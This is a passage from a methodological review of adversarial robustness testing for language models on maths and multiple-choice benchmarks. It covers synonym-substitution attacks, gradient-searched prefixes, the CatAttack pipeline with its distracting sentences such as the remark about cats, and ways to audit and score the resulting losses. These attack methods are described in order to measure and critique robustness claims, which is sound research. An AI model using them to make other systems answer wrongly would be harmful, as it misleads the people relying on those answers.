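*MSCR* (2025) tests word replacement on models that solve mathematics problems. For each word in a problem, the attack collects candidates from three sources: words with similar vectors inside the model, a dictionary of synonyms, and the predictions of a second model that fills in blanks. It substitutes one candidate at a time and gives the altered problem to the target model to solve. The search stops at the first wrong answer, which a commercial model then checks. In one case, replacing the name "Josh" with "he" led to a wrong answer.

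The experiment covered twelve open models. These are the accuracies for six of them, in per cent, on GSM8K and on the harder MATH500:

| Model | GSM8K clean | GSM8K attacked | MATH500 clean | MATH500 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.1 | 77.8 | 92.0 | 75.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.5 | 63.8 | 81.4 | 56.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.4 | 75.6 | 93.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.9 | 65.4 | 57.6 | 45.0 |
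| Llama 3 8B | 83.0 | 47.7 | 30.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 85.9 | 36.0 | 76.2 | 49.8 |

A fall of 20 to 50 points from one changed word looks far worse than anything that typos did at similar rates, but the search itself inflates the figure. The models ran at a temperature of 0.6, a setting at which they pick words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Every candidate gives the model another chance to slip. If a model has probability p of failing on any one run, the probability that it fails at least once in n runs is

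$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A 40-word problem with five candidates per word allows up to 200 runs. A model that gets this problem wrong once in 100 runs would fail at some point in 87% of searches, even if none of the replacements did any harm. Averaging three repetitions of the whole experiment, as *MSCR* does, doesn't remove this bias, because each repetition contains its own search. Running the clean question as many times as the attack ran altered ones would remove it, and so would rerunning each altered question the model got wrong several times and counting only the new answers.

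*MSCR* partly avoids the problem in a further experiment, which tested two OpenAI models on the altered questions found for Gemma 3 27B. On GSM8K, o3's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 81.5% and GPT-4o's from 96.3% to 79.1%. Repeated chances can't explain these losses of 16 and 17 points, because the search didn't use either model.

The losses are suspiciously large, though. Gemma lost 20.3 points, and o3, a stronger model, lost nearly four-fifths as much on questions selected by a search against another model. The replacements may exploit a weakness common to all three models, or some of them may have changed the problem, as typos in numbers do. *MSCR* includes antonyms as well as synonyms among its initial candidates, so the second explanation plausibly accounts for at least part of the loss. The gap between the two models was wider on MATH500, where o3 lost only 6.8 points and Gemma lost 17.0.

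### Short prefixes in front of the question

A prefix leaves every word of the question in place. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used prefixes of three or five tokens to compare explicit and latent reasoning models. Explicit models write out their working in words. Latent models are faster because they keep it in a small number of internal vectors and write only the answer.

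For each question, the attack searched for a prefix that made a chosen wrong answer more probable than the right one. It used gradients to pick promising tokens and could test up to 1,200 prefixes per question (30 rounds of 40 candidates). The accuracies below are percentages of 300 GSM8K problems.

| Model | Kind of reasoning | Clean | Three-token prefix | Five-token prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
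| Llama 3.2 1B | Explicit | 40.7 | 30.2 | 25.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Explicit | 77.3 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| CODI | Latent | 56.0 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| CoLaR | Latent | 27.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| RoT | Latent | 24.3 | 8.0 | 4.2 |

CODI is a modified version of the Llama model in the first row, and CoLaR is a modified version of the DeepSeek model in the second, so differences in the underlying network can't easily explain the contrast. On MultiArith, an easier arithmetic test, a five-token prefix lowered the DeepSeek model's score only from 98% to 95%, but lowered CODI's from 98% to 7%.

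Much of CODI's loss of accuracy came from numbers in the prefixes. About 70% of the five-token prefixes that worked against CODI on GSM8K contained a number, compared with 1% of those that worked against Llama. When Chen and colleagues barred numbers from the three-token prefixes, CODI's accuracy was 26% instead of 7.8%. In one example, a prefix of numbers made numbers appear in the model's internal working, while a prefix without numbers left it almost unchanged.

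The search may account for some of the gap between the two kinds of model. In a latent model, the gradient can run from the answer back through the internal vectors to the prefix. An explicit model chooses discrete words in between, which interrupts the gradient and makes it less useful for guiding the attacker's search. The DeepSeek model did no worse with a five-token prefix than with a three-token one, although the longer prefix gives the attacker many more options. The search may not have found the better ones within 30 rounds.

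Chen and colleagues also tried 30 true but irrelevant statements as prefixes, such as the number of days in a week, which required no gradients or search. Of the GSM8K problems that each model solved without a prefix, the DeepSeek model still solved 86% on average, Llama 73%, CODI 64% and CoLaR 32%. For the explicit models, the statements lowered accuracy about as much as random tokens did. Ordinary variation between runs may add to these losses, because accuracy on problems a model has already solved can only stay the same or fall.

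### Distractors that fit any problem

Each prefix above was made for one question. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that would mislead a model when added to any mathematics problem. In their attack, CatAttack, GPT-4o proposed additions to a problem, DeepSeek V3 tried to solve the result, and a judge model checked the answer. If the answer was still right, GPT-4o revised its addition, up to 20 times. They used DeepSeek V3 in place of the real target, DeepSeek R1, which is slow and expensive to attack because it reasons at length before it answers.

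The researchers began with 2,000 problems and set aside the 382 that DeepSeek V3 got wrong without any attack. The attack succeeded on 574 of the other 1,618, or 35%. The four-condition table needs a score for all the questions, so that percentage can't be used directly. If the 382 problems stay wrong under attack, accuracy falls from 81% to 52%, a loss of 29 points. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) also attacks only questions that a model first answered correctly, and it warns against reading its attacked accuracy as accuracy on a random sample.

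When the researchers gave the 574 successful problems to DeepSeek R1, it answered 114 incorrectly. They checked the altered problems by hand and found that only 60% still meant the same as the original. In about 80% of those, R1's answer really was wrong. If these shares hold for all 114, about 55 are genuine failures.

From the successful attacks, Rajeev and colleagues extracted three sentences that don't depend on the problem: a piece of advice about saving money, the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question suggesting that the answer might be around 175. They added each one to 225 new problems and ran every version six times. The three sentences multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0. If the paper lists these figures in the same order as the sentences, the remark about cats had no effect on R1's error rate, although according to the abstract it more than doubles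 the chance of a wrong answer.

The best-known result, a threefold increase in R1's error rate from 1.5% to 4.5%, is weak evidence of harm. The Decoder's *cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* attributed the increase to phrases like the one about cats. But the 4.5% counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, so R1 had three chances to fail. If 1.5% is its chance of failing on a single run and errors fall at random, three runs on the unaltered problem would give 4.4%. For a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, the combined rate was 8.0%, and the same calculation gives 8.2%. Errors tend to cluster on hard problems, so the true figures for three runs on unaltered problems would be lower than these estimates. The doubling from the suggested answer is better evidence because it involves a single sentence, but it amounts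 to roughly 40 wrong answers instead of 20 in 1,350.

The added sentences affected the length of the responses more clearly than their correctness. With a sentence added, 28% of R1's responses and 26% of those from OpenAI's o1 became more than 1.5 times as long as the originals. Longer responses cost more to generate, but they don't count as degradation if the answer stays correct.

### Transfer between models

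Attacks vary greatly in how much of their damage transfers to a model that wasn't used to find them. In *PromptRobust*, instructions that had succeeded against ChatGPT lowered the scores of the open model T5-large by 5% at most, averaged over the datasets. Some transferred attacks raised scores. Word replacements found on the open model UL2 raised Vicuna's score by an average of 70%, with very wide variation between cases, probably because a small gain is a large percentage of a low clean score.

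CatAttack's problem-specific additions transferred from DeepSeek V3 to R1 in 20% of cases and to the smaller model trained on R1's outputs in about 50%. *MSCR*'s altered questions transferred far better, though some of the alterations may have changed what the question asked.

Attacks on images can transfer to the strongest current models. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports that its altered images lowered the average score of six frontier models on questions about pictures from 60.7% to 16.1%. This result is only weak evidence about prompts, because an attacker can shift every pixel slightly and text has no equivalent. Image attacks also don't transfer reliably. In tests by Chen and colleagues, images optimised against one model reduced another model's score to 0% on one benchmark but left it at 97% on a second. These scores count only questions that all the models had answered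 correctly before the attack.

A transferred attack usually does less damage than a direct search on the target model could. If it does no harm, the target may be robust, or the attack may have relied on a peculiarity of the model it was developed on.

### Failed searches and search effort

The same caution applies to direct attacks, because a search that finds no harmful edit may have missed one. A single harmful edit proves that the model can fail, but proving that it can't requires trying every edit in the search space or finding a mathematical guarantee that covers them all.

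Chen and colleagues give an example from image models of how a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. A model called LVR answered 70.7% of the questions in one benchmark correctly. They first attacked it without gradients, by making small changes to the image and keeping those that lowered the model's confidence in the right answer. Accuracy fell to 57.3% after 50 queries per question and 49.3% after 300. These results alone would have made LVR look moderately robust, but an attack with gradients reduced its accuracy to 3.3%. The 50-query search did barely more damage than 50 purely random changes, which left accuracy at 58.7% when a question was counted as wrong if any of them caused an error.

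The damage from a single attack method also depends on how hard it searches. Chan and colleagues varied how many shortlisted tokens their attack tried at each position, with 30% of GPT-2's tokens edited. With only the gradient's first choice, NLL reached 8.91, not much above the 8.52 for random tokens. With 100 candidates, it reached 11.65. The main experiment used 50 to save computing time, so this attack can do more damage than the 11.03 reported there. Most of the attack's advantage came from testing many candidates on the model, and an experimenter who tried only one would have concluded that gradients barely help.

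Accuracy under attack should therefore be reported with what the attacker could see, which edits were allowed, how many queries the attacker made for each question, and when the search stopped. A curve of accuracy against the number of queries is even better, because it shows whether accuracy was still falling at the end of the query budget. If it was, a longer search would probably have lowered it further.

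The attacker's budget also has to match across the four conditions. If the attacker gets 200 queries on clean prompts and 2,000 on prompts with typos, the extra damage in the combined condition may come from the extra queries rather than from an interaction between the attack and the typos.

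## Checking that the changed prompt still asks the same question

A model can answer a changed prompt wrongly because it is fragile or because the change has damaged the question, as when a typo turns 48 into 84. A lower score is evidence of fragility only if a careful reader could still work out the original answer from the changed prompt.

This check matters even more for attacks than for typos, because an attack keeps whatever edits produce wrong answers, and changing the question reliably produces them. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with supposed synonyms until a classifier's label changes. In one film review, it turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The label changed from positive to negative, which was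 arguably correct. When the researchers required the edits to stay grammatical and closer to the original meaning, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. For programming tasks, *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) reports that most altered prompts kept their meaning but that the more aggressive attacks risked changing it.

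### What raters should judge

Morris and colleagues warn against asking raters whether two texts are "similar", because people may say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. They instead asked raters whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the pass mark. Edits by TextFooler, a synonym attack, averaged 3.28, and those by a second synonym attack averaged 2.70.

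A changed prompt can keep its general meaning but lose a detail that the answer depends on. If a typo garbles a word that a poem must contain, the request is still recognisable, but the model may not be able to identify the word. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, a study from Harvard University, therefore had raters answer two yes/no questions: whether the changed prompt kept the overall content and intent of the task, and whether it kept the information needed to complete it. Core content counted as preserved only if both answers were yes. The raters scored readability separately, which makes sense because a prompt that is hard to read but complete is still a fair test.

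For *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues asked only whether the original answer was still correct and could still be found. Checking whether the meaning is the same can give a different result. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) had a language model judge whether edits kept the meaning, and it often rejected prompts that began with an added persona or emotional phrase, even though such a phrase doesn't change the right answer to a question like "What is the capital of France?" An edit can also keep the meaning but change the right answer. In an example from Morris and colleagues, replacing "why" with "wherefore" does this if the task is to tell modern from older English.

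Software can also compare two texts by turning each into a vector and measuring how closely the vectors align. Romanou and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.962, where 1 is a perfect match. But texts that differ only by a digit or the word "not" also tend to score high, and Morris and colleagues had to raise TextFooler's minimum similarity substantially before people agreed that the meaning had stayed the same. Raters are therefore still needed, though similarity scores can screen out bad edits.

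### Running the audit

A sound audit would go as follows:

1. Draw one random set of source questions and take its changed versions from every condition, at every strength, without looking at how the model answered.
2. Mix in some prompts with deliberate damage, to check that the raters notice it. Tran's judge accepted only 15% of edits meant to change the content, compared with 67% of those meant to preserve it.
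3. Have two people compare each changed prompt with the original, independently and without seeing the model's answer. They judge meaning and key information separately.
4. Let a third person settle disagreements, and record how often they occurred.
5. Report the share of preserved prompts for each kind of change at each strength, since an overall average can hide a severe condition among mild ones.

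The number of prompts to rate depends on the precision needed. For a margin of error e at 95% confidence, it is roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

where p is the expected share of preserved prompts. With p at 0.5, the most demanding case, and a margin of 5 points, n is 384. The study of programming tasks rated 381 prompts from a pool of 38,692, slightly fewer because the pool was finite. That pool mixed 34 kinds of change, however, so the sample held about 11 prompts of each kind, too few to show which kinds were safe.

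### Two audits with very different results

| | *Brittlebench* | Harvard study |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Typos, deleted function words, merged words, split words | Rewrites imitating second-language English; typos at three rates |
| Benchmarks | Six multiple-choice | Two multiple-choice, one of maths problems, three open-ended |
| Prompts judged | 2,400 | 360 rewrites and 135 typo prompts |
| Judge | GPT-5, with three human experts on a smaller sample | Two members of the research team, with a third for disagreements |
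| Criterion | Same correct answer, and still answerable | Meaning and key information both kept |
| Preserved | 99.8% | Rewrites: 60.0–73.3%, depending on the first language imitated. Typos: 88.3%, 76.7% and 63.3% at rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 |

The choice of judge explains part of the gap. GPT-5 flagged only 5 of the 2,400 *Brittlebench* prompts as damaged, and human experts agreed with it on 94.0% of the prompts both judged. Because GPT-5 rarely flagged a prompt, nearly all of the other 6% must be prompts that only the experts considered damaged. If their sample was typical, the experts' preservation rate was probably closer to 94%. A language model that easily reads through heavy typos may be a poor judge of what a person could recover, and it may recognise well-known benchmark questions from fragments.

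The experts' figure is still higher than every rate in the Harvard study, and differences in criteria and tasks may explain much of the remaining gap. With four answer options, a reader can often tell what a garbled question means. The open-ended benchmarks have no answer options, and one of them, IFEval, tests whether the model obeys exact instructions, so a single misspelled keyword can matter. Tran's results suggest that the wording of the criterion also matters. The judge in that study was also a language model, but it was asked whether the meaning was the same, and it accepted only 74% of word-level edits. This is weak evidence because the figure comes from six source texts.

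Typo severity explains the decline within the Harvard audit but not the gap between the two studies. The Harvard team generated typos with a tool from *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The tool's rate is the number of typos per word, so a rate of 0.7 puts 14 typos into a 20-word question. A rate of 0.1 puts in only two, yet the Harvard raters rejected 11.7% of prompts at that rate. *Brittlebench* gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, but GPT-5 would have accepted more than 99% of its 600 typo prompts even if all five of the study's failures were among them.

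The rewrites change a prompt more deeply than typos do. The Harvard team made them with a tool from *Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The tool simplifies the vocabulary, then adds errors typical of learners with a given first language. After each step, a language model checks that the text keeps its original meaning. When Lee and colleagues had people review 200 rewrites that this checker had accepted, about one in six had lost the original meaning.

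One likely reason is that the checker's instructions are to ignore missing or incorrect prepositions. In one of the paper's examples, "Joe has twice as many cars as Robert" becomes "Joe has twice many car Robert". The few prompts that GPT-5 rejected in *Brittlebench* included some in which deleting "of" or "to" had made the relation between two quantities ambiguous. The *Trans-EnV* checker therefore ignored a kind of error that matters a great deal in maths problems.

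The developers' own tests of these tools can't replace an audit of the final prompts. Zhao and colleagues asked people whether the typos looked natural, and the English ones mostly did, but they didn't ask whether the sentences kept their meaning. Lee and colleagues did ask about meaning, and 23 of 25 outputs passed for the rewriting model they went on to use. That sample is small, and the raters seem to have judged one rewriting rule at a time, whereas a finished prompt may contain several.

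### The audit of combined prompts

The Harvard team also rated prompts that contained both changes, 96 at each typo rate. At a rate of 0.1, 88 prompts (91.7%) kept their core content, compared with 76 (79.2%) at 0.4 and 68 (70.8%) at 0.7.

The study warns against comparing the first figure with the 60.0–73.3% for rewrites alone, because the two audits used different source prompts. The rewrite audit started from 45 prompts and the combined audit from 12, each rewritten in eight ways. Light typos can't explain the combined audit's better result, since they can't restore information that the rewriting removed. Its 12 prompts were presumably easier to rewrite without damage.

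The combined figures are also imprecise because they come from only 12 source prompts. One prompt that fails in all eight rewrites lowers the rate by 8.3 points, so the 96 ratings carry much less information than ratings of 96 separate questions would. The decline from 91.7% to 70.8% is more reliable than either figure alone, because the same 12 prompts appear at every typo rate. To measure how much damage typos add to a rewrite, raters would have to judge the same source prompts with the rewrite alone and with both the rewrite and typos.

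### Splitting a fall in score

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on clean prompts and 62 when the prompts contain typos. Raters check all 100 typo prompts and find that the typos changed the question in 20 of them.

| Questions | Number | Correct, clean | Correct, with typos | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged | 20 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Intact | 80 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 62 | 18 |

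Of the 18 points lost, 8 come from damaged questions and 10 from questions that the model could still have answered. Only the 10 are clear evidence of fragility. In general, if q is the share of damaged questions,

$$\Delta = q\,\Delta_{\text{damaged}} + (1-q)\,\Delta_{\text{intact}}$$

where each Δ is the fall in accuracy within its group. Here accuracy falls by 40 points on the damaged questions and by 12.5 on the intact ones, and 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 12.5 = 18.

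This calculation requires checking whether each scored question kept its meaning. A preservation rate from a separate sample isn't enough, because if 20% of the questions were damaged, that damage could account for all of the 18-point fall or none of it. The Harvard rates therefore can't simply be subtracted from the losses in that study.

A model may still be able to answer a prompt that raters say has lost its core content. GPT-5.2 solved 91% of the GSM8K maths problems at a typo rate of 0.7, although the raters found core content preserved in only 63.3% of typo prompts across the six benchmarks. Either the maths problems lost much less content than the average prompt, which is plausible because the typo tool doesn't change numbers, or the model understood questions that had failed the raters' check.

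### Dropping the damaged questions

An experimenter who wants to measure fragility alone can drop the 20 damaged questions, but has to drop them from both conditions. On the 80 intact questions, accuracy falls from 87.5% to 75%, a loss of 12.5 points. If the experimenter drops the damaged questions only from the typo condition, the comparison is between 75% and the clean score of 80% on all 100 questions, and the loss appears to be only 5 points. This understates the loss because the damaged questions were harder than average, with the model answering only half of them correctly on clean prompts. If they had been easier than average, dropping them only from the typo condition would have exaggerated the loss.

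The results in *Trans-EnV* may contain this bias. Lee and colleagues excluded questions whose vocabulary the tool couldn't simplify enough, such as complex ones about professional law. That left 7,246 of the 14,042 MMLU questions (51.6%) for basic-level English and 85.2% for intermediate English. *Trans-EnV* compares both levels with the same clean score, which appears to cover the full benchmark. If the excluded questions were harder than the rest, the rewriting lowered scores by more than the published figures suggest.

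Dropping prompts that no longer ask the same question after an adversarial attack has finished can make the attack look weaker than it is, because an attacker who had to keep the question intact would have kept searching and might have found another harmful edit. It is fairer to enforce this requirement during the search, as Morris and colleagues did, and then have people check the results.

In a four-condition test, experimenters should keep a question only if it is intact in every condition, including the combined one. This can exclude many questions. If 66% stay intact after one change and 63% after the other, and the two kinds of damage are independent, only about 42% stay intact after both. The remaining questions may also be shorter and simpler than the original set, so experimenters should publish the unfiltered scores as well. The Harvard study leaves this matched analysis to future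 work, so its measured combined effects reflect both model fragility and damage to the questions.

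## Scoring the answers and expressing the loss

After altering the questions, an experimenter has to score each reply and calculate the loss in performance from the scores. The method chosen for either step can affect whether the same replies make a model look robust or fragile.

### Three ways to state one loss

Let s₀ be the score on clean prompts and s₁ the score on changed ones, both as fractions between 0 and 1. Three figures are common:

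$$\text{absolute drop} = s_0 - s_1 \qquad \text{performance drop rate} = \frac{s_0 - s_1}{s_0} \qquad \text{error ratio} = \frac{1-s_1}{1-s_0}$$

In the best-known result of CatAttack, the search for distractors that fit any problem, the error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, so accuracy fell from 98.5% to 95.5%. This result can be correctly described as a tripling of errors, a loss of 3 percentage points in accuracy, or a drop rate of about 3%.

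The choice can reverse a comparison between two models. The table uses accuracies that Romanou and colleagues measured on multiple-choice questions, with and without random runs of spaces in the prompt.

| Model | Clean | With spaces | Absolute drop | Drop rate | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64% | 72.15% | 6.49 points | 8.3% | 1.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48% | 34.06% | 9.42 points | 21.7% | 1.17 |

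Llama lost more than a fifth of its correct answers and Claude about a twelfth, so Llama looks far more fragile by drop rate. But Claude's errors rose by 30% and Llama's by only 17%, because Llama was already making so many. The drop rate shows how much of a model's ability survives, but someone who has to catch and repair the mistakes may care more about the error ratio.

Zhu and colleagues introduced the performance drop rate because their 13 datasets used different scores, such as accuracy for classification and BLEU for translation, and their models started from very different levels. Dividing by the clean score puts these on one scale, but the result can be misleading when the clean score is low. The rate can't exceed 100%, but it has no lower limit, so a model that improves from 2% to 10% has a drop rate of −400%. If the same model loses half its score on four other datasets, its average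 drop rate is −40%, which looks like a large improvement. This probably explains why some transferred attacks seemed to help Vicuna so much. Vicuna's average drop rate for word replacements found on T5-large was −139%, with a standard deviation of 567 points.

The drop rate also understates the loss when a model can score points by guessing. The quotation marks that reduced Llama 3.1 8B to chance had a drop rate of only 50%, although the model had lost all of its above-chance performance. Subtracting the chance score from s₀ in the denominator raises the rate to 100%.

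Error ratios are unstable when errors are rare. In a test of 200 questions, an increase in the error rate from 1.5% to 4.5% means nine wrong answers instead of three. Two more errors on the clean inputs would turn this threefold increase into a 1.8-fold one, and two fewer would make it ninefold. Publishing s₀, s₁ and the number of questions lets readers calculate whichever figure they need.

### Worst cases and spread

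With more than one changed version of each question, there are more ways to summarise the result. Suppose a model answers two questions under four versions of the prompt:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | right | right | right | right | 1 |
| Question B | right | right | wrong | wrong | 0.5 |
| Score | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 75% |

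The average score is 75%. Worst-case accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly under every version, is 50%, because the model gets only question A right under all four. Spread is how far apart the versions' scores are, measured by either the range (50 points here) or the standard deviation (25 points).

Spread can miss a great deal of instability. If question A had been answered correctly only under versions 3 and 4, every version would have scored 50% and the spread would have been zero. Worst-case accuracy would have been zero, because neither question would have been answered correctly under every version. Romanou and colleagues use the lowest score of any single version, which would have stayed at 50%. This measure is milder than worst-case accuracy and should not share its name.

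Worst-case accuracy suits attacks because an attacker can choose the version. Romanou and colleagues cite Cao and colleagues (2024), who regard worst-case performance as a lower bound on capability and as more informative than the average. But worst-case accuracy can fall but never rise as versions are added, so a condition with twelve versions would look worse than one with four even if the changes were equally harmful.

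Another option is the flip rate, the share of questions on which the answer changes. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) reports that trivial edits, such as a different name or number format, changed three models' answers on 28.8% to 45.1% of mathematics problems. The flip rate is usually larger than the drop in accuracy because some flips turn wrong answers into right ones. It also needs a baseline, such as the 7.5% of answers that changed when Hu and colleagues reran the clean prompts.

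All of these measures treat an answer as right or wrong. Where a model's probabilities are available, an experimenter can see damage that hasn't yet changed an answer. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all K options:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - y_k)^2$$

where pₖ is the probability of option k and yₖ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. If the right option has a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is 0.22. At 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 the answer is still right, but the score has risen to 0.50.

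In the French typing tests by Yu and colleagues, the choice of measure changed which model looked more robust. The heavily altered questions lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 1.3 points and Qwen3-32B's by only 0.7, but the larger model's Brier score rose more, by 0.013 against 0.009. A test that will add an attack should therefore record both kinds of measure.

### Splitting the variance between questions and wording

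Romanou and colleagues wanted to know how much of the variation in a model's results comes from some questions being harder than others, and how much from the wording of the prompt. They start with the variance of all the answers, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

Let pᵢ be the share of versions under which the model answers question i correctly, and p̄ the average of these shares. For values of 1 and 0, the total variance is p̄(1 − p̄). Within one question, the variance across versions is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is zero if the model is always right or always wrong and largest, at 0.25, if it is right half the time. Averaging over questions gives

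$$\overline{p_i(1-p_i)} \;=\; \bar p - \overline{p_i^2} \;=\; \bar p - \big(\bar p^2 + \operatorname{Var}(p_i)\big) \;=\; \bar p(1-\bar p) - \operatorname{Var}(p_i)$$

and rearranging gives the split:

$$\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{item difficulty}} \;+\; \underbrace{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}$$

For the two questions in the table, the shares are 1 and 0.5, and their average is 0.75. Each share lies 0.25 from the average, so item difficulty is 0.25² = 0.0625. The variance across versions is 0 for question A and 0.25 for question B, so prompt sensitivity is (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125. The two parts add up to 0.1875, which is 0.75 × 0.25. Prompt sensitivity makes up two thirds of the total, a fraction Romanou and colleagues call the brittleness score.

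In the experiments, it was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. It exceeded half on MMLU and GPQA, while item difficulty accounted for most of the variance on the other four multiple-choice tests.

These fractions are easy to misread because they can be high even when very few answers are unstable. A model that always answers 98 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other two right half the time has a brittleness score of 51%. A second model that is always right on 45 questions, always wrong on 45 and right half the time on 10 has a score of only 10%, despite having five times as many unstable questions. The absolute size of the prompt term, 0.005 for the first model and 0.025 for the second, correctly ranks the second as less stable.

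Guessing also raises the brittleness score. If a model guesses afresh on each version of a question, no question is consistently easy or hard for it, so nearly all of its variance falls in the prompt term. Romanou and colleagues attribute the high brittleness scores on MMLU and GPQA to saturation, meaning that many models now know the material about equally well and differ mainly in robustness. On GPQA, where small models do poorly, guessing seems at least as likely an explanation. A harsher set of changes also raises the prompt term automatically, as the researchers point out, so brittleness scores are comparable only between models tested on the same set.

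### Why one run per prompt is not enough

Question B's two right and two wrong answers in the table could also be due to chance. Many systems choose their words partly at random, and a model with an even chance of solving a problem will, on average, get it right in two of four versions even if the wording makes no difference. With only one run per version, we can't tell whether chance or the wording caused the difference.

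Running each version ten times would separate them. If the wording is responsible, versions 1 and 2 give ten right answers each and versions 3 and 4 none. If chance is responsible, each version gives about five. Romanou and colleagues derive a split with a third term for this:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_{P,R}[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(\mathbb{E}_R[Y \mid D,P])\big] + \mathbb{E}_{D,P}\big[\operatorname{Var}_R(Y \mid D,P)\big]$$

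Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, D is the question, P is the version of the prompt, and R is the run. 𝔼 is an average over the letters below it, and the bar means "for a given". The three terms are, in order, item difficulty, prompt sensitivity and run-to-run randomness. Question B's variance of 0.25 counts as prompt sensitivity if the wording caused it, and as run-to-run randomness if chance did.

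With only one run per prompt, Romanou and colleagues could not estimate the last term, so they describe their prompt term as an upper bound. They set Claude Opus 4.5 to a temperature of zero, at which a model should always pick the most probable token, but they acknowledge that outputs from models behind a commercial interface may still vary. This randomness also lowers worst-case accuracy and inflates the apparent damage from an attacker's search.

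Repeated runs don't remove all the uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from the random choice of words, from data noise, which comes from testing a limited sample of questions. An experimenter can measure prediction noise by rerunning the same questions, but this doesn't show how the model would have done on other questions.

It helps a great deal to compare the clean and changed versions question by question. Suppose that, of 1,000 questions, 50 go from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, so that accuracy falls from 80% to 77%. Treating the two scores as independent samples gives a 95% margin of about 3.6 points on the 3-point drop, which could then be chance. The paired calculation uses only the questions that changed:

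$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.05 + 0.02 - 0.03^2}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 points, and the drop is clearly real. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* likewise finds that paired comparisons can detect differences several times smaller.

### When the scoring program causes the loss

A model can give the right answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognise. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of the sensitivity to wording that earlier studies had reported. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve templates for each. The templates, meaning the text around the question, differed in the instruction, in whether the options had letters or numbers, and in how the model should phrase its reply.

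They scored the replies in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method counted the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, regardless of what the model would have written. The other method used an LLM judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question and judged whether the model's reply matched the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The paper also gives a range of 0.17 under the judge, which must be an error, because twelve scores with that standard deviation can lie at most about 0.025 apart. The ranking of the four open models was also more stable under the judge, where the average rank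 correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, produced nearly the same scores.

One template suggests why the rigid method failed. It asks for a reply beginning "I have chosen option". A model that obeys would start with "I", so the probabilities it gives to the bare options at that point are a poor measure of its choice. On MATH, where the scoring program could recognise equivalent formulas, its results were about as stable as the judge's, so the problem isn't with rule-based scoring in general.

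Correctness on individual questions often changed even when average accuracy was stable. Hua and colleagues had three students check 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates, using one model per benchmark. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions overall, 86% on ARC-Challenge and only 52% on GPQA. The researchers present this as evidence that templates matter little, but about one question in four, and nearly half on GPQA, changed between right and wrong at least once. Since the models always chose the most probable token, sampling can't explain much of this. The changes largely cancelled out in the average, as in the example where both the spread and the worst-case accuracy were zero.

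Hua and colleagues showed that bad scoring can make a model appear sensitive to changes in the prompt template, which is a reason to check the scoring in other studies. Their experiment varied only templates, and a misspelled question can hide information that a reworded instruction leaves intact, so the result does not establish whether typos and attacks do real harm.

### Studies that require an answer letter

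Many of the losses reported so far come from tests in which the model has to name an option. The criticism applies to some of them more than others.

Yu and colleagues also took the most probable option as the answer, the method that failed badly for Gemma-2. But they gave the model the same instruction and options whether or not the question contained typos. Any mismatch between the expected and actual reply format should affect both scores about equally, so it can't easily explain the difference between them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires the task, answer format and scoring method to stay constant when comparing prompt versions. *Flaw or Artifact?* deliberately used templates that asked for different formats, so it didn't meet this requirement.

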